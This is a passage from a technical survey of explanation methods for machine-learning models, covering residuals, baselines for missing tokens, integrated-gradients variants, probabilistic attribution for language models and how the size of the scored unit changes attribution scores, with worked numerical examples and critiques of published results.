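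One answer is to store the discarded detail separately. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, define a domain mapping as a pair of functions. The first, φ, splits the input into an interpretable part z and a residual r. The second, ψ, combines them again, so that ψ(φ(x)) = x for every input. The rewritten model is

G(z; r) = F(ψ(z, r))

The attribution method varies z and holds r at the value it had in the original input.

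Their application is a ball bearing with a crack in its outer ring. The machine vibrates briefly each time a ball hits the crack. Engineers compute the envelope, the outline of the vibration's changing strength, and then the envelope's frequencies. A peak at the rate at which balls pass the crack indicates the fault. The envelope alone can't restore the vibration because it lacks the rapid oscillation inside the outline, so Decker and colleagues keep the phase of that oscillation as the residual:

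ψ(z, r) = T⁻¹(z) · cos(r)

T⁻¹ turns the frequencies back into the envelope, and the cosine supplies the oscillation. This step is linear in z when r is fixed, so existing software can treat it as one extra layer.

The residual is not a neutral choice. Suppose we describe the signal (3, 1) only by its mean. We can restore the samples if we also keep the half-difference, or if we keep the first sample:

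| Residual held fixed | Model as a function of m | Gradient | Score of the mean, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-difference, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| First sample, 3 | 6 − 2m | −2 | −4 |

Raising the mean while holding the half-difference fixed moves both samples and doesn't change the output. Raising it while holding the first sample fixed moves only the second sample, which lowers the output. The mean has the same value in both rows, so its score has no definite meaning until the user states the residual.

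A fixed residual also gets no score of its own. For bearings, setting the envelope to zero produces a silent signal whatever the phase. With that baseline, the envelope's scores add up to the full difference between the model's outputs for the vibration and for silence, so they include the effect of what the model learned from the phase.

Decker and colleagues trained three networks on bearings with artificial damage and tested them on real faults. For faults that engineers could also detect from the envelope, they measured how much of the absolute score fell on the frequencies that engineers check. The convolutional network had the highest share and found 96 percent of the real faults. A recurrent network ranked second on both measures, finding 81 percent, and a fully connected network ranked last, finding 64 percent. Decker and colleagues suggest using such scores to predict which models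 will generalise, but three models would rank in the same order on both measures by chance one time in six. On faults that left no clear peak in the envelope, the shares were much lower for all three networks, so they must have used other cues.

Holzapfel and colleagues used the plain Fourier transform to examine bearings from the same collection. Two different architectures gave the same four bands, between about 600 and 10,000 hertz. The machine rings at these frequencies after an impact, whereas the envelope's frequencies show how often the impacts occur, which an engineer needs to know to locate the fault.

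Singh and colleagues note that a residual can also hold what an approximate inverse fails to restore, x − T⁻¹(T(x)). In one example, they use topics learned by a separate model to explain a fake-news classifier that takes word counts as input. The topic with the highest average score for "fake" included the words "clinton" and "emails". A few topics restore the word counts only roughly, so a score that ignores the residual explains the classifier's response to an altered article rather than the original.

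### Descriptions with no way back

Even a residual may not help with a photograph of a face. "Smiling" is a natural unit that a network can detect, but ψ would have to produce the same face without the smile. *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020) computes Shapley values for learned features that a second model can map back to the original input. The second model must be able to generate realistic inputs.

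Malach, Meiseles and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations*, do without the way back. Their method, Latent SHAP, needs only a one-way function h from the input to the description, such as a network that lists the attributes of a face. Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Latent SHAP*, give the steps in an earlier version:

1. Mix the input's vector entries with those of background examples, run the model on each mixture and describe each mixture with h. This produces a library of descriptions with known outputs.
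2. For every combination of units, build artificial descriptions that take those units from the input and the others from the background examples.
3. Estimate the output for each artificial description as a weighted average of the outputs in the library, with more weight on similar descriptions.
4. Average the estimates for each combination and fit the regression that yields Shapley values.

The estimate in step 3 replaces the inverse. The model never receives an input that matches the artificial description, so the quality of the library limits the quality of the scores. The scores add up to a difference between estimates, which may not equal the model's actual output minus its average output.

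The weights in the 2022 version also smooth the estimates heavily. The formula computes a similarity between 0 and 1, then applies a softmax, so an exact match gets at most 2.72 times the weight of the least similar description. Suppose the library has two entries, an exact match with an output of 0.9 and a very different one with 0.1. The estimate is 0.68 instead of 0.9. With hundreds of entries, it can move close to the library's average, which shrinks all the scores.

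Bitton and colleagues tested the method on a classifier with eight inputs, using principal component analysis as the description. This transform has an inverse, so they could compute ordinary SHAP scores in the new units and compare them with the method's scores. With 200 background examples, the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.93, where 1 means identical proportions. Small errors in the description lowered it to between 0.78 and 0.90. Computing SHAP scores for the original inputs and then transforming the scores worked very poorly. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the scores, so this test can't detect the shrinkage.

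They also explained a network that predicts whether people labelled a celebrity's face "attractive". The explanation used 39 attributes from a second network. For one photograph, "high cheekbones" was the seventh most important attribute with 50 background examples but fell out of the top nine with 150. Malach and colleagues also report tests on dSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes, and applications to language and cybersecurity.

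Bitton and colleagues argue that the face explanations make sense because the scores agree with correlations in the data. Heavy makeup, for example, is correlated with the label "attractive" and tends to raise the prediction. But Latent SHAP would probably produce this agreement even if the network ignored makeup. If the network responded to studio lighting, which is not among the 39 attributes, and made-up faces were more often photographed in a studio, outputs in the library would be higher for made-up faces and the method would attribute the increase to makeup. Editing the makeup in a photograph and running the network again would show whether the network responds to makeup itself, but this requires the ability to alter inputs, which Latent SHAP was designed to do without.

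## What stands in for a missing unit

Anyone who scores words or packets has to decide what the input looks like without them. Leave-one-out and Shapley values need a replacement for each missing unit, and integrated gradients needs a baseline. Even gradient times input implicitly compares the embedding with zero.

The choice can reverse a score. Take a linear model with weights (1, 1) and a token with the embedding (2, 1), so that the output is 3:

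| Baseline | Vector | Output on the baseline | Token's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| Padding token | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Mask token | (3, 1) | 4 | −1 |

Leave-one-out, Shapley values and integrated gradients with summed entries all give these three scores, so changing the method would not settle the disagreement. The token raises the output compared with a zero vector and lowers it compared with the mask token. The score of −1 may therefore reflect a property of the mask token rather than show that the word counted against the verdict.

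### Ways to remove a word

| Replacement | Positions of later tokens | Grammar | Similarity to training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | move forward | may break, or the meaning may change | only real tokens, sometimes a normal sentence |
| Zero vector | unchanged | gap | usually matches no token |
| Padding token | unchanged | gap | known from outside the text, not from within it |
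| Mask token | unchanged | gap | known to BERT from its first training, missing from most GPT-style models |
| Average embedding | unchanged | gap | usually matches no token |
| Likely words | unchanged | usually intact | closest to ordinary text |

Deleting a word, seemingly the most literal way to remove it, can also change how the rest of the sentence reads. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, and deleting "good" leaves a fragment. Every later token also moves one position earlier, so the change in output includes the effect of that move.

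The other replacements keep the positions, but the model may not treat a replaced unit as missing. Attention layers normally ignore padding, so the model wasn't trained on padding tokens that they can attend to in the middle of a sentence. BERT was trained to fill in mask tokens, but these replaced only a small share of each text, and fine-tuning for a task such as sentiment classification usually includes none.

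Masks work better for diffusion language models, which learn to generate text by filling in masked positions anywhere in it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the baseline for such a model, because the model has learned to treat it as "no information at this position". Models that generate text from left to right have no input trained to mean this, and zero vectors and padding are equally unfamiliar to them.

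Another option leaves the text as it is and sets the attention weights for the removed token to zero, so that the other tokens can't attend to it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) uses this method alongside deletion and the mask token, and averages the results. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one method, but it can also hide disagreement about the sign. For example, 3, 1 and −1 average to 1, although one of the three results is negative.

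Replacing a word with likely alternatives keeps the sentence natural. A program can try "great", "bad" and "long" in place of "good" and average the model's outputs, giving more weight to more probable words. The score then compares "good" with the words that usually appear in that position. If most of them are also positive, "good" scores close to zero, even if the model's output depends on having a positive word there.

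The user can also pick the replacement. In the prompt about Dave the lawyer, Miglani and colleagues replace "Dave" with "Sarah", "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" and "lawyer" with "doctor". They recommend replacements that fit the context, and warn that deletion and padding can produce inputs unlike natural text, on which the model's output may be unreliable. But a score for "Dave" against "Sarah" partly measures the change of gender. Captum can score the name more generally by drawing replacements from a list of common first names.

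### What an unfamiliar replacement does to a score

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object to unfamiliar replacements because people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data. They argue that the output on an input unlike any training data depends heavily on the random starting weights and the designer's settings. Earlier researchers had a different worry, that one can't tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input looked strange. Hase and colleagues reply that for a given trained model there is no such ambiguity, since the replacement caused the change.

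They give the example of a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data. Two trained models could both rate "good" as 90 percent positive but rate the mask token as 30 and 70 percent positive. "Good" would then score 0.6 in one model and 0.2 in the other, although both models give the same prediction for every word.

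Hase and colleagues use training to make the replacements familiar to the models. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets but made the models much more robust to missing tokens. Some replacements seemed less unfamiliar to the models than others, but the extra training helped far more than the choice of replacement.

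Training a classifier on copies of its examples with words removed has to happen before anyone needs an explanation. If a company has already deployed a classifier, retraining it produces a different classifier, and the new scores explain the retrained one. The copies also keep their labels when the decisive word is gone, so the model learns to guess from whatever remains.

### Code and network traffic

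Zeros are a common replacement for a missing unit in security, but they often already have a meaning. In VulDeePecker's array, a row of zeros in the middle of a program can look like misplaced padding. In a packet, a zero byte is an ordinary value, and an all-zero header is invalid. Deleting an instruction or a packet shifts everything after it, just as deleting a word does.

FINER instead replaces a region of the input with regions sampled from harmless examples. The paper contrasts this with an established test that sets individual entries to zero. For malware, a function's score then shows how much more it contributes to a malware verdict than code from harmless software does, which is close to what an analyst wants to know. Each inserted instruction and its immediate context come from real software. The patched program might not run, but that matters little to a classifier that analyzes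 the code without running it.

The score depends on which harmless code the program happens to draw. Suppose an app has a malware probability of 0.9. If code that displays a button replaces the suspicious function, the probability might fall to 0.3. If the replacement is an encryption routine from a backup tool, it might fall only to 0.7. The function scores 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so it makes sense to average the scores over many draws and report how much they vary.

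Choosing a replacement is harder for network traffic because packets depend on each other. A packet from a harmless recording has a valid format, but its addresses and sequence numbers won't match the rest of the exchange, and the mismatch may affect a classifier's output.

He and colleagues also fine-tune their classifiers on detected malicious samples, after replacing the highest-scoring regions and labeling the results harmless. As with the extra training for text, this makes the replacements familiar to the classifiers. But it also teaches them that the highlighted regions were the malicious ones, whether or not they were.

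### Why there is no word halfway

Integrated gradients uses a baseline and also evaluates the model at points between the baseline and the input. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is a black image, these points are darker versions of the photograph. Word embeddings, however, are a finite set of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the point halfway between a zero vector and the embedding of "good" is almost certainly not the embedding of any word.

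Sanyal and Ren argue that gradients at interpolated points may be misleading, because the model has only learned to process real embeddings. A trained mask token doesn't solve this, because training covers only the two ends of the path from the mask to a token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* incorrectly describes the whole path as states the model was trained on.

Researchers have proposed three changes to the path and tested them mainly on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019, with film reviews as input.

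### Discretized integrated gradients

Sanyal and Ren's method from 2021 bends the path so that it passes close to real words. For each word in the text, it works backwards from the word's embedding w to the baseline w′:

1. Find the nearest neighbours of w in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor. One version takes the neighbour with the most entries between those of w and w′. The other takes the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment in step 3.
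3. Keep the anchor's entries that lie between those of w and w′, and replace each of the others with w − (w − w′)/m, where m is the number of steps.
4. Add the adjusted point to the path, let the anchor take the place of w and return to step 1 until the path has m points.
5. Multiply the gradient at each point by the movement to the next point and add up the products.

If w is (4, 1), the baseline is (0, 0), m is 10 and the anchor is (3, 2), the first entry of the anchor can stay because 3 lies between 0 and 4. The second entry lies outside the range from 0 to 1, so it becomes 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The path goes through (3, 0.9), which is near a word but is not one.

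On the film-review dataset SST2 with DistilBERT, the average distance from the path to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 for ordinary integrated gradients to 0.310. This measure is the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the highest-scoring 20 percent of words. Sanyal and Ren report better results than earlier gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

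Their other results cast doubt on the explanation. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between closeness to words and performance on a related test averaged only 0.32, ranging from −0.68 to 1.00, and each correlation was computed from just three data points. The careful search for anchors also mattered less than one would expect, since on the IMDB dataset, anchors chosen at random from the whole vocabulary achieved about nine tenths of the improvement on that test.

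Bending the path also means that adding steps moves the sum of the scores further from the total it should equal. With ordinary integrated gradients, this error fell from 8.1 percent at 10 steps to 0.7 percent at 300, but with the discretized version it rose from 2.3 to 11.0 percent because each additional step adds another detour. Sanyal and Ren therefore keep the number of steps small and insert midpoints between neighbouring points on the path.

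### Sequential integrated gradients

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, raises a different objection to the ordinary path. All the words fade at once, so halfway along the path the model receives a sentence in which every word is half gone, and its meaning may have little to do with the original. The sequential version therefore changes one word at a time:

1. Replace word i with the mask token and leave all the other words in place.
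2. Move in a straight line from the mask to word i and average the gradients.
3. Multiply them by the change in the word's entries and add up the results.
4. Repeat this for every word, then scale the scores of the whole sentence by a common factor.

Before the scaling, the entries of word i add up to

F(x) − F(x with word i masked)

A word's total score under the sequential method is its leave-one-out score with a mask token. The path affects only how that total is split among the word's vector entries, which a report with one score per word doesn't show. Leave-one-out therefore gives the same ranking, apart from the error in approximating the integral. For a 25-word sentence, the sequential method with 50 steps takes 1,250 forward and backward passes, while leave-one-out takes 26 forward passes. Enguehard reports that the sequential method took about five days for 2,000 IMDB reviews on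 BERT.

Like leave-one-out scores, the sequential scores don't add up to the total change. On SST2 with BERT, their sum differed from it by 4.82, compared with 0.304 for ordinary integrated gradients.

### The uniform version

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, return to paths near real words. They note that the discretized path can move far from both ends because each anchor is a neighbour of the previous one. They instead place equally spaced points on the straight line, then look for an anchor near each point and adjust it as before. This keeps the path close to the line but takes more computation than either earlier method.

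They also use the mask token as the baseline instead of padding. With 50 tokens, a text made up only of masks gave an output of 0.08, against 0.69 for padding. With a single token, the outputs were almost the same, 1.36 and 1.40. A baseline output near zero is convenient because the scores then add up to nearly the whole output.

The median error in that sum was between 15 and 31 percent across their tests, compared with 30 to 110 percent for the discretized method. Both ranges are far above the 5 percent that Sanyal and Ren allowed. Comprehensiveness on SST2 rose from 0.301 to 0.389 with DistilBERT but stayed at 0.293 with BERT.

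These comparisons change both the path and the baseline. The SST2 results for ordinary integrated gradients are identical to those Sanyal and Ren published for a padding baseline, so the SST2 comparison doesn't show what the new path contributes on its own.

### Does the path need real words?

One can reply that the path need not consist of real inputs. If the output changes smoothly, completeness holds for any path, even if the points in between aren't words. The choice of path doesn't affect a word's score when only that word changes, and when several words change, it affects only how the total is divided among them.

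If this reply is wrong, paths near real words should do better with any baseline. Enguehard tested both a padding and a mask baseline, with these results for comprehensiveness on SST2:

| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Integrated gradients | mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
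| Discretized | mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Sequential | mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

The discretized method outperforms ordinary integrated gradients, which follows a straight line, when the baseline is padding, but not when it is the mask. This holds for all nine combinations of model and dataset. Changing the baseline improved ordinary integrated gradients more than bending the path did, and its scores with the mask also exceeded the 0.389 and 0.293 that Sinha Roy and Kundu report for their method.

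Comprehensiveness is a safer measure than log-odds for comparing the two baselines, because the log-odds test apparently used the baseline token as its mask. Gradient times input uses no baseline token, yet its log-odds score on BERT moved from −0.454 to −0.263 between Enguehard's two sets of results, while its comprehensiveness stayed at 0.092.

These results support the reply, but they don't show that the mask is the best baseline. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared four baselines on BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals. Zero, padding and average embeddings performed about equally well on four datasets, and the mask was slightly but consistently worse. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero embedding,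 mainly because the model's output on it was low.

Enguehard also tested RoBERTa and found the mask much better than padding, so the architecture can't explain the disagreement. The studies used different tasks and fine-tuning, and Aghababaei and colleagues ranked words by the absolute value of their scores. Users therefore have to compare baselines on their own model.

Aghababaei and colleagues also tried the sequential method. It took 4.66 seconds per text instead of 0.45 and scored better only on comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. They didn't test the discretized method because Sanyal and Ren's own results showed no consistent benefit on RoBERTa.

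The reply fails for models whose output jumps. If the output is 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second, the gradient is 0 on both sides of the jump, so integrated gradients returns 0 even though the output rose by 1. Something like this can happen in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. A small change in an embedding can change which experts receive the token.

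*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this on OLMoE-1B-7B with 120 questions and a zero baseline. When the model chose its experts anew at each point of the path, the scores missed the total by a lot. Keeping the experts chosen for the original input reduced the error substantially. The scores then describe a model with fixed experts, so a word gets no credit for causing a switch of experts. In a masked-diffusion model without such switches on the path, more steps reduced the error as usual.

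Even on a smooth path, each word's share of the total depends on how the model behaves between real embeddings, which training doesn't determine. Paths that stay near real words reduce this dependence but don't remove it. Comparing only the model's outputs on real tokens avoids it.

### Letting the language model fill the gap

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do this for models that write from left to right. They define a missing token as one whose identity is unknown. The position stays, and any token in the vocabulary could be there. If p is the prompt, r the response and p₋ᵢ the prompt with token i unknown, the score is

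Aᵢ = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p₋ᵢ) ]

The model gives the numerator directly. The denominator is an average over all tokens t that could fill the gap:

P(r | p₋ᵢ) = Σₜ P(r | p with t at position i) · B(t)

B(t) is the probability of t given the rest of the prompt, including the words after the gap. A left-to-right model predicts a token only from what comes before it, so Shilpika and colleagues compute B(t) with Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of t given the earlier words by the probability of the later words given the earlier words and t, then divide by the sum of the same product for every token in the vocabulary.

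Take the prompt "The dog barked at the" and the response "postman", and let "dog" and "cat" be the only words that fit the gap:

| Word | Probability after "The" | Probability of "barked at the" | Product | B | Probability of "postman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.036 | 6/7 | 0.20 |
| cat | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 1/7 | 0.06 |

The average probability of "postman" is 6/7 · 0.20 + 1/7 · 0.06 = 0.18. "Dog" therefore scores log(0.20/0.18) = 0.11. The score is small because "barked" already implies a dog. If the prompt had contained "cat" instead, the score would be log(0.06/0.18) = −1.10. A negative score means the response is less likely with this token than it is on average across the replacements.

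Shilpika and colleagues found such a case in a prompt that labelled a short text "Passage". Llama-3.2-1B split the label into the tokens "Pass" and "age", and "age" had a negative score. The model's preferred token in that position was "entence", the end of "Sentence". Replacing "age" with "entence" produced the non-word "Passentence", but it turned a confused response into a coherent one that gave the right year.

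This kind of removal needs no special token, and the replacements fit the model's predictions for that position. But the replacements depend on the model, so two models' scores for the same word are measured against different alternatives. Even a word the model uses may score low if the rest of the prompt makes it easy to predict.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Replacing each token in a 30-token prompt, one at a time, with every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary gives 1.5 million versions to evaluate. Treating a three-token word as one unit would mean summing over 50,000³ combinations, more than 100 trillion. Shilpika and colleagues suggest keeping only the most probable replacements, but they haven't tested how much this changes the scores. They ran the full method on seven prompts, using eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters each. On six of the models, it was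 usually the best of six methods or close to it, though seven prompts are too few for a general ranking.

Their method keeps the response fixed and lets only prompt tokens go missing. When the output is a single token in the middle of a response, the user also has to decide whether the tokens the model wrote before it can go missing. In Nguyen's tests, these earlier tokens received 29 percent of the total attribution when they were eligible for a score, compared with 25 percent for the question. If a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", "Le chien est" helps predict that an adjective comes next, while "black" determines which one. To find the source of "noir" in the prompt, Nguyen keeps the earlier French words fixed and scores only the English ones. The scores then divide the prompt's contribution, given those French words, among the English words.

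## How large a unit should be

After choosing a replacement for missing units, the user has to decide how much text to replace at once, and this choice changes the scores. For example, a detector might output 1 if the tokens a, b and c are all present and 0 otherwise, where a and b are two pieces of one word and c is a whole word.

If a, b and c are separate units, whichever is added last changes the output from 0 to 1. Each is last in a third of all orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the word's two pieces, a and b, total 2/3. If a and b form a single unit, that unit and c are each last in half of the orders, so the word scores 1/2. The gap is larger with leave-one-out. Removing any token lowers the output to 0, so a and b score 1 each, or 2 in total, while the whole word scores 1.

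Shapley values divide every interaction equally among the units that take part in it, so the sum of a word's token values can differ from the value the word gets as a single unit. The two differ when a word interacts with another that the tokenizer has split into a different number of pieces. If a word in five pieces interacts with a word in one piece, and all six pieces take part, the longer word gets 5/6 of the effect with tokens as units, instead of half with words as units. An interaction inside one word causes no difference, because the word receives all of it either way.

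This can reverse the sign of a word's score. In the earlier "not good" example, the interaction of −0.6 was split evenly, which left "good" with a score of 0.1. Suppose the tokenizer cuts "good" into three pieces that have no effect unless all three are present. The three pieces then receive three quarters of the interaction, and their scores add up to 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05, so "good" appears to lower the output only because the tokenizer split it.

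### Owen values and integrated gradients

Owen values, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, restore agreement between the two levels. They average over only the orders in which the pieces of a word stand next to each other. In the detector example there are four such orders: abc, bac, cab and cba. Token c comes last in two of them, and a and b in one each, so c scores 1/2 and a and b score 1/4 each. The scores of a word's pieces always add up to the word's Shapley value, because the pieces arrive one after the other and together make the same change as the whole word.

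Owen values also need fewer runs. For ten words of three pieces each, exact Shapley values for the pieces require 2³⁰ runs, more than a billion. Owen values require only 31,744, one for each version in which at most one word is incomplete. However, under Owen values *a* scores half as much as *c*, although the detector depends equally on both. These scores make sense for comparing words but would mislead a reader who compares tokens.

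Integrated gradients needs a smooth function, so let the detector be the product abc, where each token's value runs from 0 to 1. At a point α on the straight path, the gradient for each token is α², which averages 1/3 over the path. If one switch s sets both a and b, the function becomes s²c. The gradient for s is then 2α², which averages 2/3, the sum of the attributions for a and b. In general, by the chain rule, adding the integrated gradients of a unit's parts gives the integrated gradient of the whole unit, as long as the baseline and the path stay the same.

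| Method | a | b | Word made of a and b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, three tokens | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 (sum) | 1/3 |
| Shapley values, two words | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Owen values | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Under integrated gradients, both levels give the split word a 2/3 share, which is still the larger one. They agree only because the path doesn't depend on the units. In sequential integrated gradients, the path changes with the unit size, so before scaling the two levels disagree, just as they do under leave-one-out.

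In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) add up token scores to get sentence scores, both for SHAP, a sampled form of Shapley values, and for integrated gradients. They justify the sum by completeness and by assuming that features are independent. But completeness fixes only the total over all units, and statistically independent features can still interact inside the model. For SHAP, they also mask whole sentences directly. The detector example shows that summing token scores and masking whole sentences can give different scores even with unlimited samples.

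### Merging subwords into words

Anyone who already has token scores needs a rule for merging them. The earlier example "unbelievable!" had scores of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.05 for the three pieces of the word and 0.10 for the exclamation mark. The last two columns of this table show how often a word would score above 0.9 if each piece received a meaningless random score between 0 and 1:

| Rule | "unbelievable" | "!" | One-piece word above 0.9 | Three-piece word above 0.9 |
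|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.30 | 0.10 | 10% | 88% |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.45% |
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.10 | 10% | 27% |
| First piece | 0.05 | 0.10 | 10% | 10% |

Summing tends to rank words with many pieces higher when most scores are positive, and to push them to both ends of the ranking when positive and negative scores are equally common. It is the only one of these rules that preserves completeness, as is also true for vector entries.

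The mean has the opposite bias. High and low scores within a word balance out, so long words gather in the middle of the list and short words fill the top and bottom. A decisive piece also counts for less when endings with little effect follow it.

Giving a word the maximum of its pieces' scores favours words with many pieces, since they have more chances of a high score, but this bias is weaker than with the sum. The maximum also ignores negative scores when any piece is positive, so a word with scores of 0.1 and −0.5 gets 0.1. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) uses the maximum to compare explanations of BERT with words that people had marked as important. One high-scoring piece is then enough to find a marked word, but rare words with many pieces are also more likely to appear among the top results by chance.

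Using only the first piece's score doesn't favour long or short words, but it discards the scores of the other pieces. One Italian tokenizer splits "studentessa", a female student, into "studente" and "ssa", so the first piece's score doesn't show why a model chose the feminine form.

Summing is the best default for combining scores that satisfy completeness. With masking, the user can mask all pieces of a word together, so there are no separate scores to combine.

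### Merging tokens into sentences

The same biases are stronger for sentences because their lengths vary more. Suppose each token scores 0.01 in a 30-token sentence and 0.04 in a 5-token sentence. The sum, which measures a sentence's total contribution, ranks the long sentence first, by 0.30 to 0.20. The mean, which measures how concentrated that contribution is, ranks the short one first, by 0.04 to 0.01, as do the maximum and the first token.

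Zafar and colleagues sum the scores. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, score how much each sentence influenced each later sentence by averaging over all pairs of tokens from the two. For methods based on masking, they mask whole sentences instead of averaging.

Their results therefore depend on more than the attribution methods. In one test, they removed prompt sentences in descending order of score and measured the area under the curve of the original answer's probability, where lower is better. On questions that require several facts, integrated gradients scored 0.474 and sentence masking 0.341 for Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model. Averaging may explain part of this gap, because the test removes whole sentences and so favors a ranking by total effect, while averaging ranks long sentences lower.

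### Precision, stability and readability

The main argument for small units is precision, because opposing attributions within a larger unit can cancel out. The sentence "The acting is superb but the plot is dull" can score 0 although both "superb" and "dull" mattered, like the packet whose header and content cancelled out. But units can also be too small to capture meaning. Mihaila notes that token scores may miss phrases such as "not bad".

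Attributions over large units should be more stable because there are fewer of them to estimate. Zafar and colleagues tested this on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, using four models from 2018 and 2019 (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each). They ran SHAP ten times on each text and compared the top quarter of the units across runs. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the median overlap was 12 to 67 percentage points higher when they masked whole sentences than when they masked tokens.

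Masking whole sentences gives more stable scores than masking tokens, and the number of samples explains much of the difference. Zafar and colleagues used 2,048 masked versions plus two for each unit. That is enough to cover every version of an 11-sentence text, which has 2,048, but a 200-token text has 2²⁰⁰. When they instead added up token scores, sentences were often less stable than tokens, so merging unstable token scores for display doesn't make them more stable.

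They also trained each model twice from different random starting weights and checked whether the explanations matched. For BERT on film reviews, the two versions had an identical top quarter of sentences in 53 percent of cases, but never an identical top quarter of tokens. Having fewer units makes identical sets more likely by chance, but not by enough to explain this difference. In a review of eight sentences, two random rankings share the same top two in 3.6 percent of cases. Sentences matched better than tokens in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were all four models on Wikipedia articles.

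Another test by Zafar and colleagues gives weaker support for using sentences. It checks whether explanations of a trained model differ from those of a model with randomised upper layers, as they should. For BERT on film reviews, the two models' top sentences had no overlap in 49 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for tokens, which Zafar and colleagues count in favour of sentences. But two random rankings of eight sentences have no overlap in their top two 54 percent of the time, while the top tokens in two random rankings of 200 nearly always overlap somewhat. The difference between sentences and tokens could therefore come from the number of units alone.

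The evidence on readability is also weak. Zafar and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label texts with no highlights, with highlighted words or with highlighted sentences. The highlights covered about 10 percent of each text.

| Highlights | Accuracy, film reviews | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Time, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% | 2,292 s |
| Words | 80% | 61% | 3,134 s |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% | 2,047 s |

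Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentences are significantly more effective than tokens, but their tests of accuracy don't support this. The comparison between words and sentences gave p = 0.03 for film reviews and p = 0.10 for Wikipedia, both above their significance threshold of 0.017. On film reviews, people did best without any highlights. Participants were asked to find the correct label, which isn't the same as understanding what the model relied on.

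Sentence highlights may have their own distortions. Schuff and colleagues found that sentence length also influenced people's answers, with words in short sentences getting higher ratings. Their study covered only highlighted words, so how the length of a highlighted sentence affects readers is still unknown.

Removing a large unit can also leave more natural text than removing a small one. A review without its third sentence usually still reads normally, though a "he" or "it" may lose its reference, whereas a sentence without its verb is ungrammatical. This advantage depends on deleting the sentence rather than replacing its tokens. Zafar and colleagues replaced each missing token with the marker for unknown words, and Walker and Ewetz used end-of-sequence tokens. A long run of such tokens may be at least as unusual an input for a model as a single one.

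### Sentence and word scores that agree

Readers often want to know which sentence mattered and which words in it. If a program scores the two levels separately, the top word may not be in the top sentence. *Explaining Black-box Model Predictions via Two-level Nested Feature Attributions with Consistency Property* (2025) introduces a method, C2FA, that estimates both levels together. C2FA runs the model on texts with random sentences masked and on texts with random words masked. It then fits a linear function to each set of outputs, as LIME does, under the condition

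αⱼ = βⱼ₁ + βⱼ₂ + … + βⱼₙ

Here αⱼ is the score of sentence j, and the β values are the scores of its n words. Masking either kind of unit then helps to estimate the scores of the other.

The paper attributes disagreement between separate estimates to too few samples and to a model that responds differently to masked words than to masked sentences. Interactions can also cause it. In the detector example, a LIME regression with equal weights on all possible versions gives c a score of 1/4 if a and b are separate words and 1/2 if they form one word. Neither score contains sampling error. C2FA would have to return a compromise between them, so the condition can also hide a real difference between the levels.

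C2FA works well when few runs are available. In one experiment, a network classified whether any photograph in a set of three to five showed a cat. C2FA located the cat about as well using 50 versions of the set with regions masked as the next-best methods did using 150.

In another experiment, C2FA explained a BERT classifier on 1,000 Amazon reviews. Its word scores did better in a deletion test than every other method's, whatever the number of samples. Its sentence scores, estimated from only five versions with masked sentences, were the best when it had at least 200 versions with masked words. With fewer, methods built on MILLI, which scores the members of a set, did as well or better.

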